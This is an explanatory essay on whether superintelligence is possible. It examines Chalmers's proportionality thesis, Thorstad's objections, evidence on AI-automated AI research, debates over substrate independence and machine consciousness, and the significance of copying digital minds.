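Chalmers's original argument relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people have an intelligence of 100 and can build a machine with 110. If a 10 per cent gain in the designer's intelligence produces a 10 per cent gain in the intelligence of the machine it can build, the next machine has 121 and the one after it about 133. The 49th machine passes 10,000. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent,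 then 5, then 2.5), no machine reaches 122.

He then restates the argument without intelligence, using two abilities that he calls G and H. It has three premises:

1. Greater G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems that have more G than people do.
3. Large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H, an ability that we care about.

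G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning. If the premises hold, both abilities will explode unless something interferes, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system.

This version answers much of the many-dimensions objection, because researchers can test programming without deciding what intelligence is. The other dimensions still matter, though, because programming skill might explode without bringing much skill at science, war or peacemaking, as Chalmers accepts. He replies that G and H need not occur in the same system, as long as systems with more G can create systems with more H. For example, a brilliant programmer with no gift for diplomacy might still write a program that is good at it. He calls it an open question how closely different abilities are connected.

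Chalmers's restated argument still needs more than a ranking of programmers. Each machine in a series may be better than the last while the series approaches a ceiling, as in the series that never reaches 122. "Proportionate" increases also have to be measured in amounts, and Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the machines that gain 10 per cent each time gain a fixed number of points instead, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing score. Anyone using the argument has to explain why one scale is the right one.

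Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is brief. He says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

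Chalmers also repeats a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that it would not, partly because the limits of pupils' brains would bring diminishing returns. The parody has the same logical form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't show that AI design will be different from teaching.

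### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given good reasons to expect sustained growth of this kind. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. His doubts are about the growth that is supposed to follow, so they would remain even if intelligence were one quantity.

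Most of the doubts come from the history of research. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one by the 2000s. Progress also slows when one part of a process resists improvement. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a program's work, the whole program becomes at most ten times faster, however much they speed up that part. Energy, money and the laws of physics also limit progress. Thorstad thinks that a claim as ambitious as an intelligence explosion needs very strong evidence to overcome these doubts.

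He finds the Turing example far too weak. It comes from one moment very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many generations of machines. It also wrongly equates intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

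Bostrom's argument assumes even faster growth. In his formula, growth is exponential if recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, stays constant while effort rises in step with intelligence. He also considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and the formula then gives infinite intelligence after 18 months. He supports this case with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he treats as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort grew, and that by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971.

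Thorstad's remaining argument is weaker because it depends on the choice of scale. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, performance rose at best linearly as computing power grew exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR has since published one, although its time horizons aren't amounts of intelligence.

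The other doubts don't depend on a scale of intelligence. Researchers can measure, at least in principle, whether ideas become harder to find faster than machines become better at finding them.

### AI doing AI research

Machines now do a large part of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. They also describe an estimate of a number called *r*, which bears on Thorstad's point about ideas. It compares how fast improvements in AI expand the automated research workforce with how fast further improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates after full automation if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2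 to 1.9.

These figures already allow for diminishing returns, so they are some evidence that AI research could avoid the pattern of drug research. The evidence is limited because the estimates assume that AI does all of the research and that nothing else holds it back. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven explosion may be impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

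Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that this loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual increase has been around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, but is rising.

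That comparison would hold on a different scale. If Epoch made its points half as large, each would have to add about 7.5 per cent and would actually add about 4.5. Capability is only an intermediate step in a loop that starts and ends with algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit because it describes how much computing power it takes to train a model of a given standard. We can therefore ask whether AI research will become self-reinforcing without first deciding how to measure intelligence.

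Cunningham and colleagues bring multiple dimensions back into another part of the model by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI might become much better at improving AI without improving nearly as fast at everything else. Chalmers raised the same possibility about G and H.

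*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one candidate for G. It tests how well an AI model plans experiments and draws conclusions from them, on eight research problems such as choosing training data for a language model. The model only describes each experiment, and a separate AI program, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours on a single AI chip, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

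The score is a ratio of computing time. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time. By that measure, scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration, so even for one well-defined skill, whether progress is speeding up depends on what we measure.

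The problems had quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though that figure is very uncertain with so few problems. They also searched 540 of the models' final submissions for components not already in the research literature and found none. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that the models were less original than the experts. But it leaves open whether AI could keep improving once the known ideas run out, which is when Thorstad expects progress to slow.

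TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how well more than 90,000 research proposals from six models matched the ideas in papers people later published. The models reached 18 per cent of the human level.

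Agreement with people is an imperfect test, since a brilliant new idea might match nothing people had thought of. But when experts in *IdeaTaste* judged proposals without knowing who had written them, they rated lowest the ones that matched no human paper. In late 2026, AI was therefore ahead of experts at one part of research but behind them at choosing problems. If choosing problems stays difficult for machines, it could become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

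Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their results to the economic model. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to people, it would do so only in the upper half of that range. They assumed that skill on eight small problems grows at the same rate as skill in a leading laboratory, so they call these calculations naive extrapolations.

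The evidence for the proportionality thesis is much better than it was in 2010, but nobody has tested the thesis directly. A direct test would measure how much better at research a model's successors become as the model itself improves, over several generations.

### Is there much room above human ability?

Even a strong feedback loop would achieve little if people were already close to the best possible mind. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, thinks intelligence has such a limit. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet rejects talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000 and describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since any further improvement eventually becomes marginal.

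Some limit must exist, because no learner can learn more from its experience than the experience contains. But that doesn't tell us how close people are to it. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't like height but calls the rest of the statement mostly wrong. People turned out to be far from the limit at chess but have reached it at noughts and crosses, so there may be plenty of room for improvement in some abilities and none in others.

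Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities. He adds that speed and numbers could take machines far beyond people even if their methods of thinking were no better. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of scientists in the Manhattan Project achieved in years. Greater speed and numbers would not change Chollet's ratio, which measures how much a mind gets out of a given amount of experience. So even if the ratio is bounded, machines could still be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which concerns performance.

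A small improvement in accuracy per step can also greatly increase the chance of completing a long project. Suppose that a project has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about one such project in 23,000, while someone who gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish more than a third of them.

This shows that even a low ceiling on one measure of intelligence would not by itself keep machines near the human level, but it leaves open how far above that level they could go.

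### Realists and pluralists

People who accept all of these results can still disagree about what they mean. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace this disagreement to two views of intelligence. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists hold that there are many kinds, each suited to particular surroundings, and that ranking them is a mistake. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well on featureless ground but badly in a forest. Pluralists therefore see no sense in asking whether the ant navigates better than a person.

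Realists and pluralists interpret the same results differently. As language models grow, they improve at many tasks together, which realists take as progress towards general intelligence and pluralists take as programs getting better at whatever the benchmarks test. When a model fails at planning or at understanding other people, realists expect engineers to add the missing component, while pluralists take the failure as a sign that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a person.

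According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists worry most about superintelligence and look for general methods of controlling it. Pluralists worry more about harms in particular areas, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and prefer separate rules for each use of AI.

This describes many researchers well, but views about risk don't follow from views about intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that intelligence is a simple scalar, yet they are among the people most worried about superintelligence. A pluralist could fear a machine that is superhuman only at hacking, persuasion and designing weapons, because those abilities would be enough to do great harm. A realist who expected slow progress could give priority to misinformation. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that many researchers hold mixed views.

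Under the strictest form of pluralism, every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, and so does every surviving species. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the word "intelligent" would then no longer distinguish anything. They suggest that pluralists should ask about other properties, such as how dangerous one system is to another, which is close to the question at issue in arguments for superintelligence.

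Some of the disagreement can be tested. Some pluralists expect certain failures to be hard to engineer away, and the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 counted against that prediction for one kind of puzzle. But rapid progress on a benchmark can't show that a single capacity produced it. Both camps could accept that machines had overtaken people at nearly every task and still disagree about whether the machines had more of a single quantity, intelligence.

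### What each step requires

Arguments for superintelligence combine several claims, most of which need much less than a single scale of intelligence. The table gives the weakest kind of ordering that would support each claim.

| Step | Weakest ordering it needs |
|---|---|
| AI matches people at most cognitive tasks | An order on each task, and an agreed list of tasks |
| AI greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | An order in each domain and some way to recognise a large lead, but no total |
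| AI designs AI better than people do | An order on one ability |
| Each system designs a better designer | An order on the same ability |
| The improvements lead far beyond the human level | Amounts of design skill, or another reason to think that the gains won't shrink towards a ceiling |
| Other abilities rise too | A separate order for each ability, and evidence that connects it to design skill |
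| The climb from human level to superintelligence takes months or years | An order that identifies the start and the end, and a calendar |
| Intelligence grows exponentially | A ratio scale, and a reason to prefer it to a rescaled version |
| One curve shows intelligence rising from below the human level to far above it | A single order for all the minds on the graph, with meaningful gaps between them |

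## Can cognition run on something other than a brain?

Even a perfect scale of intelligence would do little for the argument for superintelligence if only brains could think. Good's five steps take an ultraintelligent machine for granted, so his supporters also need a reason to believe that a machine could do a person's intellectual work. Discussions of this often run three claims together:

- The performance claim is that a machine can achieve whatever human cognition achieves, such as proving theorems or designing computer chips.
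- The mind claim is that a machine can have mental states, such as believing that it will rain or understanding a sentence.
- The consciousness claim is that a machine can have experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that machine.

Someone could accept one of these claims and reject another. A pocket calculator gets its sums right, but hardly anyone thinks it has beliefs about numbers. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, which suggests that a mind can have beliefs while it has no experiences.

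Arguments about the power of machines depend only on the performance claim. If a machine designs a faster chip, the chip is just as fast whether or not the machine understood what it was doing. Chalmers explicitly judges intelligence entirely by a system's outputs and its dispositions to produce them. He adds that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they were not conscious. The other two claims matter for different questions, such as what people would owe to machines and whether anyone could survive being uploaded.

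### Functionalism and multiple realisability

The main philosophical case for machine minds is functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does, not what it is made of. A turnstile's two states can be defined the same way. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. These rules fully define both states, so a guard who takes coins at a gate can have the same two states as a steel turnstile.

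The American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed functionalism in the 1960s by comparing mental states to the states of a computing machine. On this view, pain is the state that injury usually causes and that leads to wincing, distress and attempts to escape. An octopus has a very different nervous system from a person but may well feel pain. If it does, pain can't be one particular state of the human brain. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different physical systems can realise the same mental state.

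Octopus cognition isn't evidence that silicon would work too. Clocks can be made with pendulums, springs or quartz crystals, but not out of just any material. Functionalism similarly leaves open which materials can support the right organisation. The critics Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro also doubt the animal examples. They argue that multiple realisation requires two systems to do the same job in relevantly different ways, and that human and octopus vision may not differ enough.

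Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* distinguishes functionalism, the view that the mind is the brain's functional organisation, from computationalism, the view that this organisation is a kind of computation. A heart, for example, is defined by its function, but pumping is not computing. Only the combined view, computational functionalism, implies that running the right program is enough to have a mind. The performance claim, that something other than a brain can do the same tasks, needs neither view, since a schoolchild, an abacus and a calculator can all add 17 and 25.

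### What the Church-Turing thesis leaves out

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently gave exact definitions of calculation by rules. Turing based his on an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of instructions. According to the Church-Turing thesis, such a device can carry out any calculation a person could do by following explicit rules, given unlimited paper and time. Turing also showed that one universal machine can imitate all the others, which is why the same laptop can run a spreadsheet and a chess program.

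Some people conclude from this that a computer could reproduce human thought. The full argument needs two more premises:

1. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that follows explicit rules.
2. Some calculation of this kind reproduces what a brain does closely enough to match its cognitive performance.
3. A real computer could do that calculation with an affordable amount of memory and time.
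4. So a real computer could match the cognitive performance of a brain.

The thesis supplies only the first premise. Whether some calculation can reproduce what a brain does is a question about the physical world. No Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems, such as working out whether any given program will ever stop. Nobody has found a physical process that solves such a problem, but mathematics alone doesn't rule one out. Even if a calculation can reproduce what a brain does, whether it is practical to run is an engineering question.

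The physical premise is easier to accept because a simulation doesn't have to match the brain exactly. Signals in the brain are noisy, so a person's ability to reason can't depend on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage. A simulated brain would soon have different thoughts from the original, but it could still reason as well as a person. Similarly, a climate model can produce realistic weather even though it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

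### The emulation argument

Chalmers uses these ideas to argue that human-level AI is coming. He defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

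"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is something that interferes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build such systems. A machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every organ other than the brain seems to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees little evidence that the brain is different. Since he judges intelligence by behaviour, a successful emulation of the brain would be intelligent almost by definition.

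The premise about emulation is the most demanding. Chalmers supports it by claiming that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating all of those in a brain would emulate the brain. This supplies the physical premise missing from the Church-Turing thesis, but it does not account for the computing resources required. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles with two possible states each can require 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, an emulation would have to leave out most of the physics and use a simpler description, perhaps of neurons and their connections. Nobody has shown how much detail that description would need to preserve the brain's performance.

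Emulating brains would not by itself make machines more intelligent than people. Chalmers points out that, past a certain point, emulating brains more accurately does not produce more intelligent systems. He suggests that emulations could still lead to greater intelligence by running on faster hardware or by teaching researchers how the brain works.

His other argument for human-level AI, which doesn't depend on emulation, is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. This gives some reason for optimism, but less if evolution needed extraordinary luck or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

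### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a huge rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand the conversation, and that a computer following the same rules would have nothing the man lacks. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

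A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and understanding might belong to the man, the rule book and the paper together. A single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some of his opponents think the man's head would then contain a second mind that does understand Chinese. This is hard to find convincing without already accepting functionalism.

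Searle also pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation of 17 plus 25 gives the real answer, and a simulated chess player makes real chess moves. The dispute is therefore about whether a simulation of understanding would really understand.

Searle's Chinese room argument makes little difference to arguments about machine power. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so he grants that a program could match human performance, at least in conversation, and denies only that running the program is enough to produce a mind. He also thought that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as one and allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too.

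### Biological computation and consciousness

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed in 2025 that the brain's material is part of its computation. Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, describes three properties of this computation and concludes that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". First, the computation combines sudden events, such as the firing of a neuron, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Second, it has no clean division between software and hardware, because processes at every scale, from ion channels (tiny gates in a cell's membrane) to the whole brain, affect one another. Third, the brain's limited energy supply shapes what it can represent and how it learns.

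If this is right, a program that copied only the brain's higher-level functions would leave out part of the brain's computation. That part may not matter for every task, though. Two people whose brains differ in many details can both do long division and get the same answer. Milinkovic accepts that digital systems can become more capable, and he thinks a synthetic mind might not need living tissue, as long as its hardware computed in a similar way to the brain. His theory therefore challenges the idea that ordinary computers could be conscious or have "mind-like cognition", but not the performance claim.

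In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports that he is still open to consciousness in a different kind of AI that is "in some relevant sense alive".

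Functionalists reply that a difference in material doesn't by itself show that consciousness requires biology. A simulated metabolism doesn't burn sugar, but *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can still perform a similar function to the biological one. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, proposes that consciousness doesn't depend on any particular material, and that computational systems can have it if they are capable of second-order perception, roughly the ability to perceive their own perceiving.

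Researchers have no agreed test for whether cognition can run on something other than a brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that combines confidence in different theories of consciousness with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, it gave results from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The team, which includes Seth, Legg and Hutter, warns that this is not an established range for the probability that these language models are conscious. The team also considers consciousness and intelligence separate in principle, although many features that might indicate consciousness are also useful for general intelligence.

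Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, call substrate independence a debatable metaphysical hypothesis and argue that AI is not conscious, however sophisticated its behaviour. Their view does not rule out a machine designing a better machine, so people who firmly reject machine consciousness can still expect machines to become very powerful.

### Gödel's theorem

The remaining objections do bear on performance. One of them relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could check every proof. If such a system is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, there are true statements that it can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose used this to argue that no computer could match a human mathematician:

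1. Suppose that a program could match a mathematician. Everything it can prove would then belong to some formal system, F.
2. Gödel's method produces a statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
3. If F is consistent, then G is true but F can't prove it.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can do something that the program can't.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the mathematician knows G is true. The reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would also have to know that F is consistent. But F would have to capture all of a person's mathematical reasoning, so it might be far too complicated for anyone to check, and mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. Putnam made essentially this reply in 1960.

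Chalmers adds that even if the argument succeeded, it would not rule out artificial intelligence. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, an ordinary computer would not be enough, but engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill doesn't consist of following symbolic rules. Chalmers gives a similar reply to this objection, which is that an artificial system could work in some other way, for example as a neural network. Language models have since shown that neural networks can be very capable.

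### Does intelligence need a body?

Francis Heylighen, commenting on Chalmers's paper, argued that intelligence could not arise in a closed system like a brain in a vat because it depends on a rich exchange with the world through the senses and muscles. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technologies. Kelly similarly writes on The Technium that people think with their whole bodies, including the nerves in the gut.

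This is a reason to doubt that an isolated computer could match people at everything. But machines can have cameras, microphones and motors. A program that runs some code, reads the error message and tries again is also interacting with the world, if only a small part of it. Heylighen's objection is most convincing for skills that people learn by handling things. Many AI models have done badly at predicting where a ball will fall, for example. The objection is least convincing for mathematics, where a computer can test an idea without access to the outside world.

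Under the stricter definition in *Glamour muscles* (2023), an embodied system must continually maintain and revise its own form and actively resist destruction. Having a body or moving through space is not enough. By this standard, a program that can't move might be more embodied than a machine that walks. If intelligence depends on this kind of embodiment, giving a language model a walking body would not bring it closer to intelligence, but the definition doesn't limit intelligence to biological systems either.

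### Energy and cost

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that substrate independence ignores energy. Real information processing needs energy, and how much depends on the material, so the processing depends on the material too. Thagard means that changing the material significantly changes what the system can do. He doesn't conclude that AI is impossible, or that the same process can never run on two different materials.

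The difference in power use is large. Thagard cites an estimate that a neural network the size of the human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers. The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

| System | Approximate power | Equivalent number of brains |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 1 |
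| Whole human body | 100 watts | 5 |
| Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at full load | 700 watts | 35 |
| Brain-sized neural network on conventional computers | 500 megawatts | 25 million |
| Computing equipment in Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | 47 million |

A large data centre can train new models or answer questions from a great many people at once, so these figures don't show that it needs 47 million times as much energy as a person to solve one problem. Power is also only the rate of energy use, so a fair comparison must include how long each task takes. It should also count the energy used for learning, which is much higher for AI. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years, and the computing equipment in Colossus 2 uses that much in about 13 seconds.

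Even a very inefficient machine can be cheap to use. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less.

Suppose all $3 went on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The model would then have used 30 kilowatt-hours, nearly 190 times what a brain uses in an eight-hour day. At the same rate, the brain's energy would cost less than 2 cents, but the expert's salary for the day would be hundreds of dollars. The $3 price leaves out much of the cost of developing the model, but it shows that using more energy than a brain doesn't necessarily make a machine more expensive than a person.

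Efficiency also depends on hardware design. Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of neurons, such as sending signals only when necessary. Thagard describes one with a million artificial neurons that runs on 70 milliwatts. At that rate, matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 6 kilowatts, or 300 times the brain's power, though artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones. This supports Thagard's point that materials and design matter, but it makes efficiency an engineering problem rather than an obstacle in principle.

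Kelly objects that the Church-Turing thesis assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. A simulated brain that ran a thousand times slower than a real one would take almost three years to do a day's thinking. Kelly infers that very human-like thought requires very human-like tissue. He expects such tissue to be so expensive that having a baby would be easier, much as Bowden had said in 1962.

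But a different material can also be faster, as calculators are at arithmetic. Kelly's conclusion is about thinking like a person, and matching what people achieve doesn't always require that. He expects machines to solve problems that people can't, and considers their different ways of thinking their main advantage. His objection is therefore stronger against brain emulation than against the performance claim.

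### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no computer can solve large cases in practice. They conclude that any AI systems people build in the short run are "at best decoys".

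The proof concerns AI that learns from examples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out how it works:

1. Suppose that an efficient method could learn from examples of situations and people's behaviour in them. It would have to find a program of limited length that predicts the behaviour noticeably better than chance.
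2. Now take a different problem, which other researchers have shown to be intractable. It provides examples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs. Either a short program predicts the outputs perfectly, or no short program does much better than guessing, and the task is to decide which.
3. Give these examples to the learning method. If it finds a program that beats chance, a perfect one exists. If it can't, none does.
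4. The learning method would therefore solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy objects that the method only had to learn human behaviour, while the examples in the intractable problem can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including one designed to be unpredictable. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those examples.

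He shows that the same reasoning would imply that learning to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection is intractable, although neural networks had learned to do this by 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable. General problems often have easy special cases, and the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn. To prove that it is hard, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. The proof would also have to allow for learning methods with built-in tendencies that suit the task, just as those of convolutional networks (a type of neural network) suit photographs. Parts of human behaviour may well be unlearnable. For example, nobody could learn to predict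 messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but a machine wouldn't need to do that to match human cognition.

Even a corrected proof would not rule out other ways for machines to match human performance. An emulation would copy the brain's structure instead of inferring it from behaviour. Machines can also surpass people without learning from them, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. The claim of van Rooij and colleagues is therefore relevant to performance only when machines learn from human behaviour, and they have not proved it for that case.

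### Evidence from physics and mathematics

The best evidence for the performance claim is what computers have already done. In *TheoPhysEval*, several of Astra's answers that first looked wrong were right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. AI has also settled well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

An AI model from Anthropic produced a proof that overturned two long-standing assumptions in computer science. One was that the number of steps needed to check whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero must grow roughly as *n*<sup>2</sup>. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof and reduced the exponent to 1.9992. The saving is tiny in practice, but many other results had relied on the assumption that no such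 saving was possible.

OpenAI also published AI solutions to two problems in optimization. Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution disproved a conjecture about the shortest paths between corners of many-dimensional shapes, and a computer has checked the proof.

These achievements show that silicon chips can do some intellectual work that was recently beyond any human expert. In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI, and said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades. AI may still not match people at everything, but it has progressed much faster than his remark suggests. The models learned a great deal from human writing, and people chose many of the problems, but neither fact means the work requires a brain.

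But the performance claim covers everything human cognition achieves, and physics calculations and proofs are unusually easy to check. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 per cent. AI was also still worse than people at judging which research problems were worth pursuing.

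Computer-checked proofs can't refute Penrose directly, because any theorem proved this way is provable in the checker's formal system, so it can't be one that the system is unable to prove. But they do show that any limit of the kind he describes still allows some of the hardest mathematics people have attempted.

None of these results helps decide whether machines have minds or are conscious. Searle could say that his room would produce the same proofs without understanding them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems but say the real goal of mathematics is understanding. They are concerned with the understanding that mathematicians gain from a proof, and even a flawless machine could fail to provide it.

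## What does it matter that digital minds can be copied?

OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, far more than one mathematician could seriously attempt in a career. Each new mathematician takes more than twenty years to educate, but once a company has trained an AI model, another copy costs only the hardware and electricity to run it. Machines might therefore achieve far more than people even if no single machine were more intelligent than a person.

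This part of the case for superintelligence also avoids most of the problems of measuring intelligence on a scale. The number of copies and their speed are both measured on ratio scales, so "ten times as many copies" has a clear meaning that "ten times as intelligent" lacks. It is still unclear whether more copies, or faster ones, amount to more intelligence.

### What a copy contains

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second network connection can transfer that in about 13 minutes, and the copy has everything the original learned in training.

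While it runs, a model keeps a working memory of the text it has processed so far. A copy of the weights alone starts fresh, as a chatbot does in a new conversation, but a copy that includes the working memory continues from the same point. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) has spent an hour reading a large program, a developer can make ten copies of it that each try a different fix without rereading the program.

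Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, calls the knowledge in a digital mind immortal because it survives the loss of any particular machine. This is possible, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) explains, because programmers write for an instruction set, a fixed list of basic operations. Any chip that can carry out those operations can run the program, even if its circuits are designed differently.

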